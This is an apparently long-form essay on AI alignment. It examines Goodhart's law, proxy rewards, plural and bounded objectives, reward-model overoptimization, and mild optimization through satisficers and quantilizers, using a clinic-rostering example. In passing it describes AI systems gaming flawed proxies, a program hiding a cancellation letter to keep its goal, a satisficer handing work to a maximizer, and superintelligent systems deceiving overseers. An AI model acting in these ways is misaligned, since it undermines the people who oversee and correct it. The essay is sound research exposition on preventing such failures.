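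In the regressional form, a plan's measured score is M = G + X, where G is its true value and X is an independent error. Suppose G and X both follow bell curves centered on zero, and X has half the standard deviation of G. A plan's expected true value is then 80% of its score, so a plan that scores 3 is worth 2.4 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 4.8. High scores overstate true value, but selecting harder for score still finds better plans on average.

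The extremal form can be much worse. Suppose the clinic has always spent one to three hours a day on cleaning. Across all recorded days, more hours for patients and callers have meant better service, so a + b looks like an excellent measure. It fails at a score of 10, which leaves no time for cleaning, but the records include no such day.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization of the measure becomes useless, from a *strong* form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

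Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To reach a high score m, a worthless plan needs an error of m, while a perfect plan needs an error of m − 1. If the smaller error is far more likely, the top-scoring plans will be mostly good. If the two errors are about equally likely, a high score provides almost no information about a plan's value.

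| Error distribution | Perfect plan's advantage in reaching a very high score | Average true value of the top-scoring plans |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 |
| Exponential, average error 0.1 | About 22,000 to 1 at every high score | Levels off at 0.90 |
| Power law, exponent 3.5 | Shrinks towards 1 to 1 | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |

Exponentially distributed error leads to the weak form, while power-law error, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, leads to the strong form. With the power law in the table, a perfect plan is only about 2.5% more likely than a worthless one to score at least 100. Extreme selection then yields plans with an average value of 0.5, no better than a random draw, even though milder selection from the same plans did much better.

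El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how much selection is safe when errors have heavy tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, being more selective than the top 14% of plans (about best-of-6 sampling) can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Heavy tails in the true value offer some protection. In one of their calculations, where the true value also followed a power law, harm began only after about 22 bits of selection. When the error has a thinner tail than the true value, harder selection makes the measure more reliable.

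These results assume that a plan's error is independent of its true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, the average true value can fall without limit. This can happen when errors have the heaviest tails among the worst plans, because the search then increasingly favors those plans.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger of hard optimization with a simulated recommendation system whose measure of user satisfaction underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards whatever it showed them. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

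In practice, designers rarely know the tail of their proxy's error, because ordinary tests involve ordinary plans, which contain few of the rare, large errors that matter under hard selection. The tail depends on the baseline too, since a different distribution of candidate plans will have a different distribution of errors. Heavy tails can also undermine the KL penalties that designers use to restrain agents.

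### How much information a safe proxy needs

The most ambitious argument for the strength view is a theorem by Marklund and colleagues about how much a proxy must convey of what people want. If it conveys too little, an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy will on average perform catastrophically. Their theorem puts a lower bound on the required information:

I(R0; R1) ≥ (1/A) · D(V ‖ W)

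The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward R0 and the proxy R1, which is how many bits the proxy reveals about the true reward. If designers convey their wishes in a fixed-length message, the message must be at least that many bits long.

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about. Marklund and colleagues average this over the environments the agent might face, and A is the highest average for any single outcome. If the world is complicated and each detailed outcome is possible in only a few environments, A is tiny and 1/A is huge.

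V is their threshold for catastrophe, stated as a level of expected true reward. W is close to the performance of an agent that skillfully maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. Precisely, it is the average performance under the best such reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and W:

D(V ‖ W) = V · log2(V/W) + (1 − V) · log2[(1 − V)/(1 − W)]

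Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case. As illustrative numbers, suppose each outcome on an endless list has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe and, in any given environment, a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Most policies lead to safe outcomes, so an agent that picks a policy at random is safe 90% of the time. A capable agent instead finds the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contains no information about people's wishes, that outcome is safe only one time in a thousand.

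Suppose the designers want the capable agent to be safe at least half the time. Suppose also that all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which one, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome at the top in about half the groups. Raising the chance of a safe top outcome in one group from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) ≈ 4 bits of information. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the proxy needs at least about 4 million bits in total.

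That is only half a megabyte, which is small compared with the data developers use to train AI systems. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the full record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to cover millions or billions of them.

However, writing out an outcome in full takes more information than identifying some safe outcome. D measures only the information needed to identify a safe outcome, which is small if safe outcomes are common. With V at 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if W were about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). The theorem doesn't establish that safe futures are this rare, so the bound is prohibitive only if we also assume that they are.

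The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about the others. At the clinic, a single rule requiring at least one hour of cleaning determines which of the 66 rosters are acceptable, so the designers don't have to specify this separately for each one. People's preferences usually have this kind of structure, and a neural network trained on examples of human choices relies on it to generalize to new cases.

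Marklund and colleagues partly address this in a second theorem. They group outcomes into known cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound keeps its form, but A becomes the attainability of a cell, which is the probability that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in it. They argue that A might be no larger than before. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is just as attainable as a single outcome in it.

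This condition is plausible for narrow cells but not for broad ones. The clinic could stay clean in countless different futures, and an obstacle to one, such as a broken mop, leaves many others open. A capable agent could almost always reach one of them, so A would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to D alone, about 4 bits with the numbers above. Cells also remain independent, although a general principle such as avoiding injury would apply to many of them. Marklund and colleagues describe their treatment of generalization as an extreme case and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

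The size of the bound also depends on the assumptions that what people value is independent of what is attainable and that the proxy reflects no knowledge of the environment beyond what the true reward conveys. In practice, designers know a good deal about which futures are likely, so they can focus on specifying those. This helps less with a highly capable agent, which might reach outcomes that its designers never considered.

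The theorem applies to any scalar reward for outcomes, including a bounded one, so capping the score does not avoid it. Its result depends on full maximization, since Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitably restrained agent can beat the uninformed baseline with a proxy that contains very little information.

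## Whether plural or bounded objectives prevent extreme outcomes

The theorems and simulations so far concern agents that maximize a single number, so they don't show whether an agent with several goals, or with a goal it can complete, would behave moderately no matter how hard it searched.

### The argument against scalar reward

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing a reward could account for all of intelligence. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a corporation. Silver and colleagues saw this as a route to general intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues likened the agent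 to the paperclip maximizer.

The safety argument in their reply has four premises:

1. Outside narrow settings such as board games, an agent has to balance several goals that conflict.
2. A single number cannot represent every reasonable way of balancing them.
3. Unrestricted maximization of a single reward is dangerous.
4. An agent with several separate rewards is safer, because designers can include safety and ethics among the rewards, and because the agent can notice an unfamiliar trade-off and leave the decision to people.

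Real tasks involve conflicting goals, but a scalar objective can take any number of them into account. The clinic's a + b already includes two. A self-driving car has to limit travel time, energy use and harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property, and a single objective could include all of these.

The pebble story is weak evidence that a single reward is dangerous, because it can be read in the same two ways as the paperclip story. If the designers added a second reward for seashells, the agent would collect seashells too, but it would have no more reason than before to leave anything alone.

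### Formats for combining goals

The clinic's goals of seeing patients and answering calls can illustrate the main formats.

- A *weighted sum* multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results, as in 2a + b.
- A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. Under a *Pareto rule*, the agent may choose any Pareto-optimal plan.
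- Under a *priority order*, the agent compares plans on the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties.
- *Maximin* ranks plans by their worst component, so a plan with seven hours of patients and three of calls scores 3.
- A *threshold* objective sets a pass mark for each component and treats all the plans that pass as equally good.
- In a *concave* objective, each extra unit of a component adds less than the one before. With √a + √b, the first hour of calls adds 1 point and the fifth adds 0.24.

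Several of these multi-component formats are still scalar objectives. Maximin gives each plan the number min(a, b), a threshold gives it 1 or 0, and a concave objective gives it a sum. The Pareto rule is not scalar, because it leaves many pairs of plans unranked. Anyone who attributes extreme behavior to objective format therefore needs to specify which kind of scalar objective is responsible, and the usual answer is the weighted sum.

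### What a weighted sum can reproduce

Silver and his co-authors note that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that combining objectives this way limits the solutions an agent can find. That depends largely on whether the agent is allowed to randomize.

Suppose an agent has n reward components, and let v = (v1, …, vn) be the average amount of each that a policy earns. If one policy earns v and another earns u, the agent can pick the first at the start with probability p and the second otherwise. It then earns p·v + (1 − p)·u on average. Every point on the line segment between two achievable vectors is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable vectors is *convex*.

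Now take a Pareto-optimal policy that earns v\*. No achievable vector beats v\* on every component. The vectors that would beat it also form a convex set, and a flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. With two components the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. This boundary passes through v\* and corresponds to a set of weights w1, …, wn such that

w1·v1 + … + wn·vn ≤ w1·v1\* + … + wn·vn\*

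for every achievable vector v. None of the weights can be negative, because the vectors that beat v\* extend upwards without limit in each component, and a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side of the boundary. So the Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum.

This result undercuts both the claim that scalar reward excludes good policies and the hope that plural rewards exclude bad ones. If an agent follows a Pareto-optimal policy that ends in disaster, that policy also maximizes some weighted sum of the same reward components. The format can still affect which Pareto-optimal policy the agent chooses, since several policies may tie for the highest weighted sum.

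Vamplew and colleagues are right that a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal outcomes when the agent cannot randomize. Suppose the clinic has only three possible rosters, which provide 10 hours of patients and no calls, 10 hours of calls and no patients, or 4 hours of each. Switching from any roster to another reduces the hours for one task, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If patients have weight w and calls have weight 1 − w, the rosters score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the mixed roster.

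If the AI can toss a coin each day between the first two rosters, it averages (5, 5), which beats the mixed roster's (4, 4), so the mixed roster is no longer Pareto-optimal. But averages may not be what people care about, because each day the coin toss leaves either all the patients or all the callers with nothing. A clinic that wants both groups served every day has a non-linear utility, which no weighted sum of averages captures. A scalar objective can still capture it, for example by scoring each day by min(a, b) and averaging the scores, so that the mixed roster scores 4 and the coin toss scores 0.

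Randomizing can also be necessary. Suppose only the first two rosters are available, and the AI must provide as many patient hours as possible while averaging at least three hours of calls. The best policy is to use the all-calls roster 30% of the time. If the designer instead gave patients and calls equal weights, every mixture of the two rosters would tie, including the one with no calls. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that problems with such constraints may have only randomized solutions.

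Vamplew and colleagues give priority orders as their example of a preference that no scalar can represent. At the clinic, though, the score 11a + b ranks all 66 rosters exactly as "patients first, then calls" does, because an extra patient hour adds 11 points and the calls on a roster can add at most 10. The two rankings can differ when the agent compares gambles. Under the priority order, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an extra patient hour outweighs five certain hours of calls, but under 11a + b it does not. Whatever weight the designers choose, the score will rank the certain calls higher once the chance of an extra patient hour is small enough.

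Lexicographic preferences, which no scalar can represent exactly, are more extreme than the scalar that approximates them, because an agent that follows them will give up everything else for the slightest improvement in its first priority.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective. One format counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Standard reward functions, which score each step separately, cannot express some tasks. Five other formats, including rules about whole sequences of events, can each express a task that the other four cannot. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no format is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques.

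The comparison covers complete rankings of policies because training often stops short of the best policy, which makes the order of the lesser policies matter. For an agent that does reach the maximum, only the top of the ranking matters. Greater expressive power does not guarantee safety, because it lets designers state harmful objectives as well as safe ones.

### Full maximization at the clinic

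The table shows the results of the format test at the clinic, with and without cleaning in the objective. The AI inspects all 66 plans and breaks ties at random. When the objective includes cleaning, cleaning comes last in the priority order, and the thresholds are three hours for patients, three for calls and one for cleaning.

| Format | No-cleaning share when the objective counts patients and calls | No-cleaning share when it also counts cleaning |
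|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 100% | 16.7% |
| Pareto rule | 100% | 16.7% |
| Priority order | 100% | 100% |
| Maximin | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of square roots | 100% | 0% |
| Threshold | 33.3% | 0% |

When the objective omits cleaning, most of the formats fail completely, for the same reason that a + b does. Moving an hour from cleaning to patients makes a roster better on patients and no worse on calls, so no roster with an hour of cleaning is Pareto-optimal. The priority order leads to ten hours of patients. Maximin and the sum of square roots both lead to five hours of patients and five of calls, which looks balanced but includes no cleaning.

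The threshold does better than the other formats, but a roster that meets it is still twice as likely to have no cleaning as one chosen at random from all rosters. Fifteen rosters have at least three hours each of patients and calls, and five of those have no cleaning. The six required hours leave less time for cleaning, and a higher threshold leaves even less. At four hours each, half of the acceptable rosters have no cleaning. At five hours each, the only acceptable roster splits all the time between patients and calls, so the bounded goal has the same effect as full maximization.

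Adding cleaning to the objective is not always enough either. In a + b + c every hour counts equally, so all 66 rosters score 10 and the AI again picks one at random. The Pareto rule gives the same result, since no roster beats any other on all three counts. Unequal weights can make matters worse. With the true reward from the triangle example, where an hour of patients was worth 2, calls 3 and cleaning 1, the AI assigns all ten hours to calls.

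Maximin on all three tasks avoids disaster because it gives two tasks three hours each and the third four, so the clinic gets at least three hours of cleaning. The sum √a + √b + √c selects the same three rosters. People usually classify maximin as a plural objective and a sum of square roots as a scalar one, so the number of scores cannot explain why both avoid disaster. Both objectives count cleaning, and under both, additional hours with patients become less valuable relative to the first hours of cleaning.

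*Saturation* is the levelling-off of a score as some quantity grows. A single component of a score can also saturate. If the AI maximizes a + b plus a bonus of 2 for at least one hour of cleaning, it schedules exactly one hour. The bonus outweighs the first hour of cleaning, which lowers a + b by only one point, and the AI gains nothing by cleaning more.

Vamplew and colleagues cite saturation in animals as evidence against scalar reward. Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so the brain has no fixed exchange rate between food and water. This is a good objection to fixed weights, but a scalar reward can also have changing exchange rates. If the reward is √a + √b + √c, where each variable is the hours spent on one task, the first hour of cleaning adds 1 point and the fourth adds 0.27.

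Keeping reward components separate can also help a system notice an unfamiliar trade-off, an advantage the table leaves out. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognizes an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and production. If it tracks these separately, it can detect that the trade-off is new and refer the decision to a person or shut down. A system that learned only a total score would have more trouble noticing. However, the system must have some measure of harm to animals, and it must actually stop or defer, which limits its optimization. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers and that plural rewards would not guarantee control.

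### Bounded goals under uncertainty

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a finite goal does not make a powerful machine moderate. Suppose its goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or some of the paperclips might be defective, so making more always slightly raises the probability of success. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips don't help, but the machine can still use up resources on counting and checking.

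The clinic's threshold behaves in the same way once the AI is uncertain. Suppose each scheduled hour succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the goal is at least three successful hours each of patients and calls. With four hours scheduled for a task, the chance of at least three successes is

0.9⁴ + 4 · 0.9³ · 0.1 = 0.948

and the chance for both tasks is 0.948² = 89.8%.

| Hours of patients, calls, cleaning | Chance of meeting the goal |
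|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4 | 53.1% |
| 4, 4, 2 | 89.8% |
| 5, 4, 1 | 94.0% |
| 5, 5, 0 | 98.3% |

All four rosters satisfied the goal when every hour was certain to succeed. Now that an hour can fail, the roster with no cleaning is the best of all 66, and an AI that maximizes its chance of success will always choose it. The score still cannot exceed 1, but the AI can no longer reach the point where it levels off. Rule-based objectives can have the same problem. In their comparison, Subramani and colleagues score a rule about sequences of events by the probability that the agent's history obeys it.

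A strict priority for safety can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the designers rank "at least one successful hour of cleaning" above everything else. With c hours of cleaning, the chance of success is 1 − 0.1^c, which rises with every hour. The AI therefore schedules ten hours of cleaning and sees no patients, to reduce an already tiny risk.

These results depend on the agent acting on any improvement, no matter how small. If the clinic had 100 hours to allocate, spending 50 on patients and 50 on calls would give an almost perfect chance of success. Moving one of those hours to cleaning would reduce that chance by less than one in 10⁴³, but a strict maximizer would never do it. An agent that accepted any roster with a 90% chance of success could spend more hours on cleaning, but this *satisficing* rule changes how the agent chooses and leaves its objective the same.

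Bounding the score makes it much easier to protect something that the objective mentions. At the ten-hour clinic, a bonus for scheduling any cleaning would have to exceed 4.3 percentage points of success, the gap between the last two rosters in the table. At the 100-hour clinic, almost any positive bonus would be enough. With an unbounded a + b, each hour of cleaning lowers the score by a full point at either clinic, so the bonus has to be larger than that. Coverage and saturation are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

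A target with a penalty for overshooting is more robust than a minimum. The body keeps temperature and other quantities within a healthy range, which biologists call *homeostasis*. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas proposes giving AI systems goals of this kind. According to his summary in a later post, such goals lower the stakes of each objective and reduce the incentive for extreme behavior.

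Suppose the clinic wants four successful hours on patients and four on calls, and the AI loses points in proportion to the squared distance from each target. With n hours scheduled, the expected loss on a task is 0.09n + (0.9n − 4)². This is 0.52 for four hours and 0.70 for five, so the AI schedules four of each and leaves two hours for cleaning, even though cleaning isn't part of the objective.

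This is partly luck, because cleaning is the only other use for the hours. If the AI could reduce the number of failed hours by spending the two spare hours supervising staff, its expected loss would fall, and those hours would go to supervision instead of cleaning. Bostrom's point about counting and checking applies here. A two-sided target removes the incentive to overproduce, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to leave resources to others.

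### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Designers can avoid the pressure towards certainty by judging the AI's actions instead of their results. The goal "schedule at least three hours each of patients and calls" concerns only the roster, so three hours of each satisfies it with certainty, even if some of the hours go badly. The AI gains nothing by adding a fourth hour of either, and is indifferent among the 15 acceptable rosters. A rule requiring at least one hour of cleaning eliminates the five rosters without any, and gives the AI no reason to schedule ten hours of it.

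The difference between a goal about an outcome and a rule about the agent's own actions is larger when the agent can affect what other people do. Suppose an office assistant program has the goal of keeping a cleaning contract in force. If a manager decides to cancel the contract, the program has a reason to hide the cancellation letter. If the program is only forbidden to cancel the contract itself, that rule gives it no reason to interfere with the manager's decision.

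Whether a rule about actions holds depends largely on how designers build it into the agent. According to *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), optimizing systems are prone to "boundary trading", in which the system treats values that should be categorical constraints as tradeable weights. For example, the bonus of 2 for cleaning is enough to keep cleaning on the roster while each hour of patients or calls is worth one point. If new equipment triples the value of those hours, a roster with one hour of cleaning scores 27 + 2 = 29 and a roster with none scores 30. The AI then drops cleaning, although nobody changed the bonus. A rule that removes the no-cleaning rosters from the list of options would still hold.

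The paper concludes that optimization itself is the problem. That is too strong for cases like the clinic, where a large enough bonus has exactly the same effect as the rule. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent whose abilities keep growing, because to make the bonus large enough, the designers would need to know in advance how much the agent could gain by breaking the rule.

Judging actions also leaves gaps. For example, an AI could schedule an hour of cleaning but book nobody to do it. If a trained model scores the actions, a hard search will tend to find actions that the model overrates, as it does with outcomes. But an unfamiliar way of getting more patients no longer earns points just because it works. The information bound of Marklund and colleagues also does not apply directly, because their theorem concerns rewards for outcomes.

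### Experiments with several reward models

Developers of language models often combine several *reward models*, which score text, into one weighted sum. Moskovitz and colleagues studied what happens when a language model optimizes such a sum. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a single collection of everyday conversations.

Two reward models scored the lines GPT-2 wrote to continue a conversation. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other checked whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of quality and variety stood in for human judgment. Training GPT-2 on either reward alone improved quality at first and then reduced it. The best stopping points for the two rewards together differed from those for each alone,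 so testing each reward separately would have been misleading.

The researchers then set the stopping points as targets. The agent had to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while reaching the target on each reward. Training did this by maximizing

v0 + μ1(v1 − θ1) + μ2(v2 − θ2)

where v0 measures closeness to the original model, v1 and v2 are the two rewards, and θ1 and θ2 are their targets. The weights μ1 and μ2 rise when a reward is below its target and fall when it is above. At any moment the agent is therefore maximizing a weighted sum, but the weights change so that each reward stops mattering once it has done its job.

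This method produced better text than a weighted sum using the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times longer. Requiring the rewards to hit their targets exactly worked slightly better than setting only a minimum, which overshot the target for intent. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results.

The experiment supports saturation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The researchers found the targets using the same quality measure they later used to judge the results, so the targets carried information about the true goal. The main objective, staying close to the original model, also restrained optimization directly. A version that penalized distance from the same targets without that objective performed worse, though possibly because its weights were fixed.

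Later methods still combine targets with limits on optimization rather than relying on the objective's format alone. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version with a single learned reward model, which shows that a stopping point does not require several objectives. When there are several, *The Perfect Blend* warns that a single stopping point is impractical because each reward model may have its own flaws. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common setup with one main objective, minimum levels for the others and a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

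Designers can also combine several models that estimate the same preference. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this reduces the damage from optimizing a learned reward. Combining models should help most when they make different mistakes. If every model leaves out cleaning, the combined estimate will too.

### Language models with balanced goals

Giving a system a plural or bounded goal doesn't ensure that it will follow that goal. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two small commercial language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For each task, the models managed simple quantities by text in ten trials of 100 steps. After every step, they received the current state and a written reward that reflected the intended objective format.

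The models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target despite random disturbances. They had much more trouble with two such quantities, even though the two were independent and could be handled separately. They often began well and then consumed far too much of one quantity, and one model increased its consumption at every step. In another task, two goods each had diminishing returns, so an even split was best. Both models frequently put everything into one good. They did much better when the instructions explicitly told them to balance the two, but sometimes still failed after a good start.

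Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models resemble runaway optimizers whose effective goal drifts towards a single unbounded quantity. An earlier post about the same tests, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, makes weaker claims in places. It reports that a model only sometimes neglected one of the two target quantities, and that some trials succeeded to the end.

The models only partly resembled runaway optimizers. In the target tasks, overconsumption lowered their reward, so a strong optimizer of that reward would have stopped. The models must have been following something other than the stated objective. Another explanation in the post by Pihlakas and colleagues is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions, which requires no optimization. The failures began well before the models ran out of room for the conversation history, so a lack of memory is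 an unlikely cause.

The tests are therefore evidence against relying on a format that exists only in the instructions, but weaker evidence about a format built into training. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that developers train language models on weighted sums of rewards, which can make concentrating on one goal good enough, and that concave rewards would make balancing the goals the best strategy. The square roots in the clinic example show that concave rewards can have this effect mathematically, but the researchers tested only finished models. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same rewards, one with a plain sum and the other with diminishing returns, then compare them on long tasks with two goals.

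## Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Since no format in the clinic example reliably protected cleaning when the objective omitted it, the alternative is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. The clinic's AI would still rank rosters by a + b, but it would choose one that scores below the maximum.

### Satisficing and its instability

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists *mild optimization* as one of eight open research problems. The aim is a system that achieves its goals fairly well, with fairly high probability, using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible. Many AI systems are mild only because they can't do any better, and that protection disappears as they improve. Designers of computer games often make their systems mild on purpose, limiting how far ahead the computer's players can search so that people enjoy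 playing against them.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Penalizing side effects does not make an optimizer mild, because a hard optimizer will also try to drive its side effects to zero. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out, because living there would change the operator's life, which counts as an impact.

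Bostrom suggested that agents could *satisfice*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer sets a threshold for its expected score and accepts any plan that meets it. It can then stop optimizing, unlike an agent that maximizes its probability of passing a threshold.

Satisficing allows mild behavior but doesn't require it. If the clinic's AI accepts any roster that scores at least 9 on a + b, 21 rosters qualify and 11 of them have no cleaning. An AI that picks one of the 21 at random leaves out cleaning 52% of the time. If it takes the first acceptable roster it finds and its search starts with those that have no cleaning, it leaves out cleaning every time. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would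 meet the requirement.

A satisficer may also replace itself with a maximizer, or build one to do the work, because either will usually meet its threshold. The clinic's AI could hand next year's rosters to a commercial program that maximizes a + b, and every roster the program produced would be acceptable. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also of others. The same problem arises inside a single decision, because taking the highest-ranked option at some step is often as easy as taking a random good one.

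### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the 2016 agenda, had already proposed a rule that makes extreme plans improbable. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organization where she worked. Her *quantilizer* uses a score, a baseline P0 and a fraction q, and it chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the plans from the highest score to the lowest.
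2. Starting at the top, keep plans until they account for a share q of the baseline probability.
3. Pick one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

With q = 1 the agent imitates the baseline, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer. With q = 1/3 and a uniformly random baseline, the clinic's AI keeps 22 of the 66 rosters. These are the 11 with no cleaning, the ten with one hour, and one of the nine with two hours, chosen by a fixed tie-break. It therefore leaves out cleaning 50% of the time, three times the baseline's 16.7%.

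Three times is the most that q = 1/3 allows. The quantilizer gives a kept plan the probability P0(x)/q and every other plan zero, apart from a plan at the cutoff, which may get something in between. So P(x) is never more than P0(x)/q. Let h(x) be the harm that plan x does in ways the score ignores, where h(x) is never negative. Then

Σ P(x) · h(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P0(x) · h(x)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, even if designers don't know what the harm is or which plans cause it.

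No other rule achieves a higher average score with the same guarantee. If a rule gives some plan x more probability than P0(x)/q, and all the harm happens to come from that plan, the expected harm exceeds the limit. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible kind of harm must therefore respect this cap on every plan. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score under the cap by giving the best plans as much probability as the cap permits.

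Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance that plan x appears among n draws is at most n · P0(x), so the expected harm is at most n times the baseline's. At the clinic, the best of three draws leaves out cleaning 42% of the time and scores 8.8 on average, compared with 50% and 9.5 for the quantilizer.

A quantilizer is certain to do better than imitation when the gain in score exceeds the extra harm it might cause. If S(q) is its average score, S(1) the baseline's and k the baseline's expected harm, the condition is

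S(q) − S(1) > k · (1/q − 1)

Suppose a day without cleaning does as much harm as losing D points. At the clinic with q = 1/3, the quantilizer beats full maximization if D is more than 1.1 and beats the random baseline if D is less than 8.4. If a missed cleaning is a disaster, D is far above 8.4 and the AI should follow the baseline, although the baseline is not very safe either.

The results change with a better baseline. Suppose again that the clinic's staff skip cleaning one day in a hundred and otherwise choose evenly among the 55 rosters that include cleaning. The table compares the two baselines and adds a penalized choice rule, with its optimization pressure set to match the quantilizer's average score.

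| How the AI chooses | Average score, random baseline | No cleaning, random baseline | Average score, staff baseline | No cleaning, staff baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the baseline | 6.7 | 16.7% | 6.0 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/3 | 9.5 | 50% | 8.6 | 3% |
| Penalized rule, same average score | 9.5 | 64% | 8.6 | 8.5% |
| Full maximization | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

With the staff baseline, the quantilizer beats imitation when D is below 128. If the designers chose q = 1/100 instead, the AI would keep only the 1% of cases in which the staff skip cleaning, so it would never clean.

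The need for a small q is a serious limitation. If only one baseline plan in a billion accomplishes a task, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to succeed reliably, and the guarantee then permits a billion times the baseline's harm. Taylor and colleagues regard the choice of baseline as the main problem. The baseline must be safe to sample from at random, but also good enough that a random plan from its top 1% is likely to solve the task. Designers might get around this by choosing a narrow domain in which the baseline does very little harm, an approach MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization.

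Quantilizers have an advantage over satisficers because their chance of building a maximizer is limited. Building a maximizer would be an excellent way to raise the score, but it is rare under a sensible baseline. If the staff would hand their decisions to a maximizer one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 will do so at most one time in 100.

MIRI reports that Taylor identified two settings in which quantilizers behave poorly, one of which is repeated choice. Suppose an outbreak occurs only if a clinic goes ten days in a row without cleaning. Under the random baseline, the chance of this in a given ten-day period is about one in 60 million. An AI that quantilizes each day separately with q = 1/3 skips cleaning half the time, so the chance is one in 1,024. Quantilizing triples the chance of skipping on each day, which multiplies the chance of skipping all ten by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

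If the harm adds up from day to day, the original factor of 3 still holds. Otherwise, the AI has to quantilize whole ten-day plans to keep that factor, and its average score falls from 9.5 points a day to about 7.6. Most baseline plans have similar average scores over ten days, so even the best third are not much better than the rest.

In the other setting, ordinary actions have very good or very bad effects. Suppose each everyday plan has a tiny chance of indirectly saving a life and an equal chance of indirectly causing a death. These effects cancel out on average under the baseline, but the quantilizer's guarantee limits only harm, so the AI might choose plans with 1/q times the baseline's chance of causing a death and no chance of saving a life.

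Arbital adds that a quantilizer would tend not to reach good long-term outcomes if they are improbable under the status quo. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a short reference page on a discussion forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Aspirations

In the SatisfIA project, people give the agent an *aspiration*, a range that its expected total score should fall within, such as 7 to 8 points. An agent that only has to score at least 7 may score 10, but an agent with an aspiration of 7 to 8 can't do so consistently, because its expected score should not exceed 8.

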